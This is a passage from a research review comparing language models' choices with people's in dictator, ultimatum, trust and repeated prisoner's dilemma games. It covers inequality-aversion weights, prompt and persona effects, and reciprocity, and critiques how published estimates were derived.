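| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 25–47% | 6% | 0.5–19% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 43–48% | 34% | 28–37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 0.5–14% | 2% | 0.1–6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 6–21% | 28% | 9–39% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 48–50% | 23% | 17–32% |
| People | not run | not run | 19% | 12–24% |

The paper calls two of these models "Opus 4.1" and "GPT-5.1," but the technical identifiers it lists belong to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

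GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave close to half in the dictator game even though the instructions recommended giving as little as possible. Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 roughly followed this advice, so their low gifts may be a result of it and a poor guide to what they would give without it. GPT-5 gave 46 percent of 20 rupees, 13 percent of 2,000 and 47 percent of 200,000, which is hard to explain by any stable preference for equality.

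It is therefore fair to say that most models up to 2025 favor equal splits under neutral instructions. This is less certain for the newest models, because the experiment that included them did not use neutral instructions.

### The spread of answers

An average can misrepresent a model's behavior. Sonnet 4.5 gave an average of 35 percent of 20,000 rupees in the dictator game, but it may never have given that share, because the reported spread is exactly what an even mix of 20 percent and 50 percent gifts would produce.

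*Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) examined the whole distribution of gifts from ten models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, over 10,000 trials each. In every trial the model played a randomly generated person with between $10 and $100 to divide. Most models usually gave either nothing or half. Ma compared them with the people in Engel's meta-analysis, of whom 36 percent gave nothing, 17 percent gave half and 5 percent gave everything. The remaining 42 percent or so gave some other amount, which most of the models rarely did. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to a continuous spread.

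For these distributions, Ma kept only trials in which the model had correctly calculated both players' payoffs. That was 96 percent of trials for Llama 3.1 70B but only 5 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the remaining trials may not be typical for the weaker models.

Wang and colleagues measured the spread of answers as the standard deviation divided by the range of allowed choices, averaged over five decisions in four games. The average was 0.231 for people, 0.218 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.110 for Qwen, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. Llama's spread is close to that of people, but it comes from random sampling from a single model rather than differences between individuals.

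GPT-4o nevertheless passed what Wang and colleagues call a Turing test in all of these games. The test draws one answer from the model and one from a person, then compares how common each answer is among people. A model that always gives a popular human answer does well because many people give rarer ones. GPT-4o can therefore pass the test in the dictator game by giving $50 every time, although no group of 100 people would all give that amount.

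### Offers when the other player can refuse

People generally give more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Only five of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested did so: Opus 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5 did not at the highest stake. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o offered more than Andersen's participants at every stake, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro always offered less. The other four offered more at some stakes and less at others. Opus 4.5 matched the human average almost exactly, but it offered 37 percent of 200 rupees, compared with 17 percent for people, and 8 percent of 2,000 rupees, compared with 14 percent for people.

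Andersen's human proposers offered an unusually low 19 percent, probably in part because the instructions discouraged generosity. In ultimatum games generally, people offer about 40 percent. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 37 percent, almost twice what Andersen's proposers offered and slightly below the usual human offer.

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the five models that did not raise their offers do not understand the game's strategy. But their two prompts differ in more than whether the responder can refuse. The dictator instructions state only that a smaller gift leaves the giver with more. The ultimatum instructions also include several sentences arguing that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer. A model that followed this argument would offer less in the ultimatum game, as GPT-4 did when its average fell from 49 to 23 percent. GPT-4 might have raised its offer under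 plainer instructions.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before answering. In one published example, with 20 rupees to divide, it wrote that the instructions pushed toward an offer of 1 rupee, but that real proposers often offer 30 to 50 percent and people often reject less than 20 percent. It went back and forth between 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees before ending on 5. Across all runs, the model's most common offer was 1 rupee. The example also shows that the model can draw on published results about the game it is playing.

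In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000, using short prompts with no advice on what to offer. The models played either for themselves or as advisers to a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. Araujo and Uhlig ran each combination at least 50 times.

| Model | Average offer | Change for each tenfold rise in the stake |
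|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | none detected |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled version | 33.1% | −5.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 points |
| People (earlier studies) | just over 40% | not run |

Half is the most common human offer in the earlier studies. Llama 3.3 70B's average offer is the closest to the human average, but only because its very high and very low offers cancel out. According to a regression that Araujo and Uhlig fitted to its answers, it offered essentially all of $10 when it played for itself against another AI. When it advised a person who faced an AI, it recommended offering about 10 percent. For most of the models, answers barely varied within a single setup, so consistent answers in one setup are little help in predicting answers in another.

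A model's offer can depend heavily on whether the responder is a person or an AI. When the distilled DeepSeek model played for itself, its fitted offer to a person was 50 percent at every stake, but its offer to another AI fell from 54 percent of $10 to 6 percent of $10,000. Gemma's offers to another AI fell in much the same way when it played for itself. When it advised a person who faced an AI, however, its recommended offer rose from almost nothing at $10 to about 86 percent at $10,000.

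GPT-5 mini's low offers can reduce earnings. It advised people facing other people to offer about 3.5 percent, which many responders would reject. If people refuse anything below 25 percent, as Araujo and Uhlig assumed, GPT-5 mini earned about 60 percent less than it could have when it played for itself against people.

### What an equal split reveals

A proposer who offers half in the ultimatum game may only want to avoid a refusal. In a revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig say that the models' offers above half "actually reflect acceptance risk." The models' stated reasons often concerned the risk of refusal. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI so that the deal would go through. Araujo and Uhlig had at first described offers above half as an "altruistic" mode and suggested that post-training had made the models too polite.

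That explanation is incomplete. People rarely need to be offered more than half to accept, and Araujo and Uhlig caution that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. Grok, Gemini and Llama also gave away most of the money in dictator games, where nobody can refuse. The wording of the prompt could partly explain the extreme ultimatum offers. The prompt gives the model $10 "to distribute" between the two players, but the required answer format uses "distribute" to mean only the other player's share. A model that entered the full $10 under that label would appear to have given everything away.

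Recipients in the dictator game can't refuse an offer, so fear of refusal doesn't explain an equal split. The split could still reflect either a dislike of unequal payoffs or concern for the recipient. A model might also choose half because it is a focal point, an answer that stands out from the alternatives regardless of its consequences.

Researchers can separate these motives by changing what a gift is worth. Suppose a dictator has $100 and the recipient gets m dollars for every dollar given. If the dictator gives x, the payoffs are equal when 100 − x = m·x, so x = 100/(1 + m). The three motives then lead to different gifts:

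| Value of each dollar given | Equal payoffs | Focal point | Concern for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | Give $80, leaving $20 each | Give $50 | Little reason to give |
| $1 | Give $50, leaving $50 each | Give $50 | More reason to give |
| $4 | Give $20, leaving $80 each | Give $50 | Strong reason to give |

Charness and Rabin's utility function makes the test more exact. While the dictator is ahead, giving another dollar lowers their utility by 1 − ρ and raises it by ρ·m, so they gain from giving only if ρ exceeds 1/(1 + m). At m = 0.25 that threshold is 0.8, and a player with a milder dislike of being ahead would give nothing, so a low gift doesn't rule out difference aversion. The version with m = 4 is more informative because a difference-averse player gives at most $20, beyond which the recipient would be ahead, while a player with social-welfare preferences and a σ above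 0.2 gives everything.

In 2023, Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker reported that GPT-3.5, when told to act as an undergraduate, tended to give away half its money, which they took as a sign of fairness. Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, repeated the experiment but varied the value of each donation. They concluded that GPT-3.5's gifts reflected a focal point and not fairness. GPT-4o's choices fit altruism better than a dislike of inequality. Similarly, GPT-4 in Leng and Yuan's experiment let the other player get ahead when this cost it nothing. GPT-4o's 100 gifts of exactly $50 therefore need not show any dislike of unequal payoffs.

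*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) also includes dictator games in which each dollar given is worth more or less than a dollar to the recipient. Few studies use such games yet, so the motive behind an equal split is unknown for most models.

If half is a focal point for these models, the proportion seems to matter more than a round figure such as $5. Most models tested by Einwiller and colleagues still tended to split amounts evenly when the amounts had 10 or 20 decimal places. An even split is also the social norm in this game. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) attributes human giving partly to the psychological discomfort of departing from that norm. A model trained on human text could reproduce the norm without giving any weight to the recipient's payoff.

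Other evidence counts against the idea that the models simply dislike inequality. In half of the runs, Polachek and colleagues told the models that they already had 493 rupees. A proposer who disliked being ahead would then have reason to offer more, unless it assumed that the responder was just as rich. Nine of the ten models offered less, and for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 the drop was about 15 percentage points. Prior wealth had no significant effect on people's offers. *ChatGPT's financial discrimination between rich and poor* varied the receiver's wealth in an ultimatum experiment and found that ChatGPT favored rich receivers, whereas people favored poor ones.

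### How wording, personas and stakes change the result

Changes in wording that would hardly matter to a person can greatly change how much a model gives. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini gave away far more when they called the currency "BTC" than when they called it "Bitcoin." Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" usually made little difference. But a longer system prompt written for DeepSeek's chatbot made several models, including ones from Google and OpenAI, more generous. One written for Grok had a similar effect.

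The answer format also affects the amounts models choose. When Wang and colleagues had models pick from a list of 21 options instead of naming any amount, the average answer changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons across their games. The list included $50, so models could still choose an equal split.

*What Do LLMs Want?* reports that hiding the social context of an allocation reliably moved models toward maximizing their own payoff, while persona prompts had a more limited effect. This suggests that part of the models' usual generosity is a response to recognizing a situation in which people share.

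Polachek and colleagues tested an ultimatum prompt that opened by asking the model to respond as if it were human, and a second version that added a sentence at the end repeating the request. The added sentence raised estimated offers by about 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Opus 4.5 and 15 for GPT-4. It made no detectable difference to GPT-5. Sonnet 4.5 offered less with the added sentence, exactly 30 percent in all 1,500 runs. The sentence usually raised offers, even from models that already offered more than Andersen's participants. It should have moved those models down toward the human average if it had brought out knowledge of how people play.

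More detailed personas do not reliably make models behave like the people they describe. Ma gave each simulated person an age, gender, income, occupation and other characteristics, along with one of 16 personality types. He then tested whether these traits and several features of the game changed giving in the direction expected from human studies. Of the 12 factors with a clear expected direction, Llama 3.1 405B matched ten and GPT-4o only two. None of the demographic or personality traits significantly affected GPT-4o's gifts.

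Features of the game had more consistent effects. Like people, eight of the ten models gave more to a stranger they would meet afterward than to one they would never meet. Most also gave less when the rules allowed them to take money from the recipient. Ma published the study in a journal in March 2026 and still concluded overall that a human-like identity does not produce human-like behavior.

Personas that state a motive have a more predictable effect than demographic ones. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) gave GPT-3.5 roles such as a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless trader, and its gifts changed in the expected direction. Such a prompt nearly tells the model what to do, so it is a weaker test of whether the model can imitate a kind of person. Mood also has some effect. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers induced sadness in models dividing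 a pot of $5 to $15. Models that reason before answering gave more, as the researchers expected people to do. The effect was weaker and less consistent in other models.

Larger stakes do not affect all models' offers in the same way. Human proposers in Andersen's experiment offered 24 percent of the smallest sum and 12 percent of the largest. Among the ten models that Polachek and colleagues gave the same task, only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered the share it offered each time the sum increased, and it started at 6 percent. Larger stakes reduced average offers in four of the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested, but the Gemini model in Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games became more generous as the amount grew. People give up more real money when they split a larger sum equally, but a model's payoff is imaginary at any stake, so there is little reason to expect models to follow the human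 pattern unless they have learned it from text.

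## How much weight models put on equality against self-interest and total gain

Several papers report stronger inequality aversion in language models than in people. Most of those estimates come from games in which an equal split doesn't reduce the total payoff, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem. When an equal outcome would shrink the total, or when players want different things, most of the models tested chose the efficient outcome or the one that paid them best. In at least one direct comparison, people chose equality more often than the models did. The main exceptions were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which usually chose the equal outcome when researchers offered it as an option.

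### How choices become weights

Fehr and Schmidt's formula has two weights, α for the dislike of being behind and β for the dislike of being ahead. Researchers usually infer α from the offers a responder accepts in the ultimatum game. Suppose the players divide a pie of size 1 and the responder is offered a share s below one half. Accepting leaves the responder behind by 1 − 2s, so it is worth s − α(1 − 2s), while rejecting is worth zero. At the lowest share the responder will accept, the two are equal, which gives

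α = s / (1 − 2s)

| Lowest acceptable share | α |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 2 |
| 45% | 4.5 |

The weight α rises steeply as the smallest share a responder accepts nears one half, so large steps between offers make the estimate of α imprecise. A responder who accepts 40 percent and rejects 30 percent could have an α anywhere from 0.75 to 2.

The dictator game provides less information about β. Each dollar the dictator gives, up to half the total, changes their utility by 2β − 1, so they give half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Dictators with a β of 0.51 and 0.99 would both give half, so an equal split shows only that β is at least 0.5.

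Measuring β requires a different choice, between keeping the whole pie and giving each player an equal payoff of z. With the pie set to 1, keeping everything is worth 1 − β to the player and the equal outcome is worth z, so the player switches at z = 1 − β. Someone who prefers $3 each to keeping all $10, but prefers keeping all $10 to $2 each, has a β between 0.7 and 0.8.

### What the published weights measure

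Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, made one of the first attempts to estimate these weights for language models. They had models such as GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 13B divide pools of $2 to $10 in the ultimatum game. They concluded that models generally had a higher guilt parameter (β) and a lower envy parameter (α) than people.

The guilt figures don't support that conclusion. Ross and colleagues set β equal to one minus the switching point, which is correct for the choice between keeping everything and an equal payoff. But their data included no such choice, so they used the model's average offer in place of the switching point. A model that offered nothing would therefore get a β of 1, the highest possible guilt, and one that gave everything away would get 0. GPT-4 offered 46 percent on average, so its β is 0.54. People offer about 40 percent in the ultimatum game, so the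 same formula would give them 0.60, more guilt than GPT-4. The human figures in the comparison come from Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 paper.

The finding of less envy is better supported because it is based on which offers the models accepted. Llama 2 13B was a clear exception, as it rejected every offer, which made its α too large to plot.

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on Google's small Gemma-7B. They report an α (aversion to being behind) of about 0.45 and a β (aversion to being ahead) of about 0.54, against typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 and 0.2 to 0.3. This would reverse the usual human pattern, in which aversion to being behind is stronger.

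Both numbers have problems. The β matches one minus an average offer of 46 percent, which suggests the same formula that Ross and colleagues used. But a selfish proposer who fears rejection might also offer 46 percent, so Gemma's actual β is unknown. The α is too high for the behavior it describes. According to Corazzini and colleagues, Gemma accepted any positive offer, and offers came in whole dollars from pools of $2 to $10. A player who accepts $1 out of $10 has an α of at most 0.125 and may have no envy at all, so Gemma probably did care little about being behind. The formula turns the same $1 threshold into an α of 1 when the pool is $3, so the average depends heavily on which pools the researchers included.

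*What Do LLMs Want?* has the largest set of estimates, covering nine open models. It reports the weights as logarithms and swaps the usual labels, so its α measures dislike of being ahead. The next table converts the figures back and adds those for Gemma-7B.

| Player | Dislike of being behind (α) | Dislike of being ahead (β) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1.10 | 3.68 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.29 | 2.59 |
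| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1.75 | 2.32 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 1.86 | 2.02 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.66 | 1.81 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 2.09 | 1.53 |
| Phi 4 | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.30 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-7B (Corazzini and colleagues) | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| People (*What Do LLMs Want?*) | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Eight of the nine models had an estimated β above 1. Taken literally, this means they would throw away a dollar of their own just to cut their lead by a dollar, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out as implausible for people. The models played a dictator game, in which most usually offered around half, and they did not throw any money away.

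The large values come from how the paper handles noise. It assumes that a model usually picks the offer with the highest utility, and picks other offers less often the lower their utility. A third parameter, λ, sets the amount of noise. Offers then become rarer the further they fall below half, at a rate that depends on (2β − 1)/λ, and the further they rise above half, at a rate that depends on (1 + 2α)/λ. The data can determine these two ratios, but two ratios are not enough to fix all three parameters. For Phi 4, a β of 0.71 with an α of zero and less noise predicts exactly the same offers as the published weights.

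If α can't be negative, the eight models that mostly offered half must still have a β of at least 0.70, which is above the human average. If a model puts positive weight on the other player's payoff even when it is behind, as players with social-welfare preferences do, then α is negative and β could be anywhere above one half, the lower limit that equal splits always give.

The weights that fit some of these models also change with the prompt. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1 percent when it advised the dictator. It offered about 16 percent when the prompt addressed it as a participant, and about 44 percent when the prompt described the game from outside and then asked it to be "Player A." Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing in any version, so the paper could not estimate weights for it.

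### Separating preferences from mistakes

A model's choices reflect its mistakes as well as its preferences. Suppose a completely selfish model can take $8 for itself or $4 for each player, and in 40 percent of runs it misreads the question and picks at random. It will share in 20 percent of runs. A researcher who treats every answer as deliberate will conclude that the model cares somewhat about the other player.

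Games with several rounds offer more ways to go wrong. A model that contributes little to a common fund may not care about its partner, or it may have failed to see that contributing now pays off later. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and mistakes together so that each can account for part of the behavior. Their utility function, leaving out a constant that only sets the scale, is

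U = m · [(1 − a) · X + a · Y] − e · |X − Y| + v · E

where X is the model's payoff, Y is its partner's and E is an environmental benefit or harm. The weight m is on money, e is on the gap between payoffs and v is on the environment. The share a divides the weight on money between the two players, so a = 0 is selfish and a = 0.5 counts both equally.

Abels and colleagues also estimate how often the model answers at random, how reliably it picks the better options, how often it looks only one round ahead, how much it discounts later rounds and how strongly it tends to repeat its last move. Running the same situation ten times helps distinguish noise from preference, because a preference should produce the same choice each time.

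One study tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.8 27B and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B in two ways. The first was a set of 15 preference tests, ten established and five new, in which the model chose among fixed outcomes and nobody else acted. The second was a set of three games, each with 500 versions, in which the model played with a scripted partner and was given the partner's rule. The games were a public goods game, one about avoiding a shared loss and one about a shared resource that can run out.

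Without instructions about what to value, all three models put almost no weight on the payoff gap in either the preference tests or the games. They weighted their partner's money about as heavily as their own in the preference tests, but gave it almost no weight in the games.

Charness and Rabin's weights make these results easier to compare with the earlier ones. In this utility function, the weight on the other player's payoff is ρ = a + e/m when the model is ahead and σ = a − e/m when it is behind. With e near zero, both weights are close to a, which is near 0.5 in the preference tests, where the total matters regardless of who gets it, and near zero in the games, where the models act out of self-interest. Charness and Rabin's human subjects had a ρ of about 0.42 and a σ close to zero.

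A player with both weights at exactly 0.5 would be indifferent among all ways of splitting $10, because every split has the same total. A slight dislike of unequal payoffs, or a habit of choosing the obvious answer, would then be enough to produce an equal split. So a model can give away half in a dictator game every time and still accept almost no reduction in the total for the sake of equality.

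The near-zero estimates of e without instructions are unlikely to come from the method failing to detect a concern for equality. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about reducing the payoff gap, the average estimate was 0.98 in the games and almost 1 in the tests, where 1 is the maximum.

Poor planning doesn't explain the shift toward self-interest in the games either. The final round requires no planning, yet every model still earned more for itself than its answers in the preference tests predicted. In tests with the 23 sets of instructions that specified what to value, however, versions of the analysis that allowed for mistakes predicted new choices better than versions that assumed perfect planning and almost no noise.

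Abels and colleagues based their estimates on one description of each game, and wording can change a model's choices considerably. They also note that when preferences and mistakes are estimated together, there may be more than one way to separate them. No people took part, so the results can't show whether people would change as much between the two settings.

### When equality reduces the total

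People do not put equality first in every task either. Difference aversion fits 75 percent of the choices in Charness and Rabin's games, but *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that pure self-interest fits 68 percent, so adding a dislike of unequal payoffs improves the fit only slightly. It also describes a 2004 experiment by Engelmann and Strobel in which a combination of self-interest, concern for total gain and concern for the worst off best explained people's choices.

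An updated version of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) gave four models the dictator choices from Charness and Rabin's experiment. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the larger total payoff, while Llama 3 70B was more selfish. When the prompt told the models to dislike inequality, they generally chose the option with the smaller gap between the players' payoffs. But DeepSeek and Llama still chose a split of 800 and 200 over leaving both players with nothing.

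Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, studied a harder problem, in which people value the same items differently. One of their examples has three items. They are worth 45, 20 and 35 to one person and 35, 40 and 25 to the other. Different ideas of fairness lead to different divisions:

| Division | First person's value | Second person's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
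| Equal values, with one item left unused | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Nobody prefers the other's share, with one item left unused | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Best for whoever gets least | 45 | 65 | 110 |
| Largest total | 80 | 40 | 120 |

The equal division leaves both people worse off than any of the other divisions would. Economists call a division efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing, and envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share.

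Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division in ten problems, 100 times each. They took the problems from a 2007 questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe, so they could compare the models' answers with people's. In most problems, the respondent divided items among others and had nothing to gain.

People chose equality much more often than the models did. In one problem where the equal division had no other merit, 33 percent of people proposed it, compared with one of GPT-4o's 100 answers and none from the other models. In another problem, where some money was available to reduce inequality, the equal outcome was also efficient. There, 55 percent of people found it, compared with 8 percent of GPT-4o's answers, 2 percent of Gemini's and none of the others. The models usually proposed divisions that were efficient, envy-free or both.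 Making the inequality much larger did not lead them to propose the equal division.

The models' proposals, at least, were therefore closer to efficient than people's were. But when Hosseini and Khanna had models choose from four or five divisions in each of five problems, including the three-item example above, GPT-4o picked the equal division more than 60 percent of the time in every problem. Claude picked it more than 70 percent of the time in every problem except the one with money. Gemini and Llama almost never picked the equal division.

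GPT-4o and Claude may have put weight on equality but failed to find equal divisions. In their explanations, the models often described giving items one at a time to whoever valued them most, which tends to produce a large total. Giving everyone the same value requires searching through many combinations. When the prompt told GPT-4o to care about minimizing inequality, it minimized inequality in only about 17 percent of its answers, and the other models did worse. A preference for a large total is a poor explanation for that result, and newer models that can search better might propose equal divisions more often.

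The menu could also have created the preference by making the equal option stand out. People never saw the menu, so Hosseini and Khanna's data don't show whether GPT-4o and Claude are more egalitarian than people who choose from the same menu. The evidence is clearer for Gemini and Llama, which didn't choose the equal option even when it was easy to choose.

### When the model judges its own share

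*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the role of someone receiving a share. In a typical case, four pirates divide ten items, and the prompt lists what each item is worth to the model. One prompt gives the model a trophy and a jacket worth $73 out of a total of $236. This share is "proportional" because it is more than a quarter of the total, but another pirate's share might still be worth more to the model.

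Han and colleagues matched the models' task unusually closely to the one people did. They had answers from 150 people, who had each judged ten cases, and gave every model the same cases in the same order, for about 1,500 answers per model. The models ranged from the small Phi-4 to GPT-5.6 Terra.

Both people and models accepted envy-free shares most often, followed by proportional shares and then by shares that met only weaker standards. Most models accepted envy-free shares significantly more often than people did, and other shares less often. People accepted shares that met only a weaker standard about half the time, while the models with the most advanced reasoning almost never did.

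The size of this gap depends on the question. When Han and colleagues asked whether the share was acceptable, people said yes 73 percent of the time and the models between 25 and 63 percent. When they asked whether the participant would keep the share or swap it with another pirate's, people kept it 31 percent of the time and the models between 26 and 46 percent. Much of the models' extra strictness therefore disappears when the participant can gain by rejecting the share.

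Envy-freeness also differs from equal payoffs. A participant who wants to swap for a better share may object to being treated unfairly, or may simply want more. Han and colleagues found in the written reasoning of three models that the swap question mostly led the models to consider their own payoff, except when the share was envy-free. Most models also judged it fair to receive a share worth at least half the total to them, even though four pirates were dividing the treasure, so there is little sign that they dislike getting more than others.

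The swaps give the best evidence of the models' preferences. In one version, participants knew how the others valued the shares. When a swap could benefit both sides, every model made one in more than 80 percent of cases, while people did so in fewer than half. When a swap would help the other pirate but leave the participant worse off, a substantial fraction of people made it, while most models never did. Phi-4 and the two Gemini models also made more swaps that helped only themselves than people did.

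In these choices, the models came closer to efficiency than people did, but mainly when the efficient choice also benefited the model making it. A model that cared about the total for its own sake would sometimes accept a small loss to give someone else a large gain. Han and colleagues interpret people's swaps that left them worse off as concern for others. Some of these swaps may have been mistakes, since people also passed up many that would have left them better off, and the analysis does not estimate an error rate for either group.

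## How models repay kindness

Language models often return a good part of the money they receive in trust games. In repeated games, many cooperate with partners who have just cooperated. These findings do not necessarily contradict the early result that GPT-4 repaid kindness weakly, because a player who cared only about equal payoffs would also repay an investor, and a selfish player would also cooperate with someone it expected to meet again. Few experiments on models can distinguish these motives from gratitude.

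### Equality can look like gratitude

Suppose an investor and a trustee each start with $10. The investor sends x dollars, and the trustee receives 3x dollars and returns y. The investor ends up with 10 − x + y dollars and the trustee with 10 + 3x − y, so they have equal amounts when y = 2x.

A trustee who wants equal payoffs, and doesn't care how the investor has behaved, therefore returns $4 after receiving a $2 investment and $20 after a $10 investment. Repayment rises with trust even though kindness plays no part. Other simple rules have the same effect:

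| Investor sends | Trustee receives | Return that equalizes payoffs | Half of the amount received | Refund of the investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $6 | $4 | $3 | $2 |
| $5 | $15 | $10 | $7.50 | $5 |
| $10 | $30 | $20 | $15 | $10 |

GPT-4 returned half in Leng and Yuan's trust game, which fits the fourth column.

The share of the money returned, like the amount, can rise with the investment even if the trustee wants only equal payoffs and isn't rewarding trust. If the investor starts with $10, the trustee starts with nothing and the investment is tripled, equal payoffs require a return of 2x − 5 dollars on an investment of x. A trustee who wants equality then returns nothing after a $2 investment, a third of the tripled money after $5 and half of it after $10.

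Repeated trust games have the same problem. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports that simulated investors and trustees both sent more over seven rounds, and attributes this to growing trust and cooperative norms. That may be right for the investors, but trustees who only wanted equal payoffs would also return more each round as long as investors kept sending more.

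Researchers could separate gratitude from a desire for equality by keeping the payoffs fixed. After a $5 investment, the trustee has $25 and the investor has $5. A researcher could give a model and its partner the same sums and say that a computer had assigned them, much as Cox did with people. A trustee who wanted equality would hand over $10 in both cases, so a larger payment after a real investment than after a computer's assignment would be evidence of gratitude.

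No one appears to have published this comparison for a recent model. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* compares the trust game with a dictator game and finds that investors send more when the other player can repay them. This result, like the control in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, is evidence about the investor's motives, not the trustee's.

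Much of the evidence for positive reciprocity in people comes from gift exchange, a labor-market game, but evidence on how models play it is just as scarce. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers 25 models and 38 games, including gift exchange, but reports no separate results for it.

### How much models return

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* compared people with ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Even without a persona prompt, the models trusted their partners and repaid them. In one-shot games, they trusted a partner about as much as people did. They differed more from people in how much they repaid, and ChatGPT-4 in particular returned more than people did. Telling the models to be selfish or unselfish changed their choices more than switching models did.

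Reciprocity is a response to what the partner does, so the multi-round games provide better evidence of it. In those games, the models adjusted to their partners erratically, and their answers varied much less than people's. ChatGPT-4 can therefore be a more generous trustee than the average person without being more reciprocal.

The banker prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* always uses the same investment, so it can't even show whether repayment changes with trust.

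Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, studied what 20 models expect a trustee to return. They showed each model the results of five earlier pairs and asked it to predict the next trustee's return. They then used the prediction to generate five new results, and repeated this 30 times. Because five results are weak evidence, a model that combines them sensibly with its prior expectations should make predictions that gradually drift toward those expectations, whatever results it saw first.

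In Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis of human experiments, trustees return an average of 37.2 percent of what they receive. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns. The predictions of Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B had two separate peaks, as if there were two kinds of trustee. The spread of the human distribution reflects differences between studies, so GPT-4.1's close match doesn't mean that it captures how much individual trustees differ.

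These are mostly predictions about other players. To check whether they also explain a model's own behavior, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 act as the trustee after seeing what one other trustee had done. They predicted its return from that example combined with a prior expectation. If the model had no particular expectation, and the other trustee had received 3x and returned y, the predicted share would be

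(1 + y) / (2 + 3x)

If the other trustee returned $5 of $15, this gives 6/17, or 35 percent. If the other trustee returned nothing, it gives 6 percent.

This formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with GPT-4.1's actual returns. Using the expectations elicited from GPT-4.1 raised the correlation only to 0.82, though it cut the typical error from 16 to 12 percentage points. Most of the predictive power seems to come from the example, which suggests that GPT-4.1 largely copied the other trustee. That would be following a norm rather than repaying kindness, since what a trustee in another pair did isn't evidence of how kind GPT-4.1's own investor had been.

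### Cooperation in repeated games

Most of the recent evidence on how models treat a cooperative partner comes from repeated games, usually the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the partner does.

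Affonso had models play ten games of this general kind, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this from the start. The reciprocity index is

index = P(cooperate after the partner cooperated) − P(cooperate after the partner defected)

where each probability refers to the partner's move in the previous round. The table shows results for some of the models, with the index in percentage points.

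| Player | First round | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Index | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91.7% | 4.1% | 87.6 | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | not given | 64.8% | 4.8% | 60.0 | not given |
| GPT-4o Mini | not given | 67.2% | 18.3% | 48.9 | not given |
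| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not given | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 | not given |
| People (earlier studies) | not given | not given | not given | not given | 10–20% |

The paper gives no human value for the index, so the figures can't show whether models reciprocate more or less than people.

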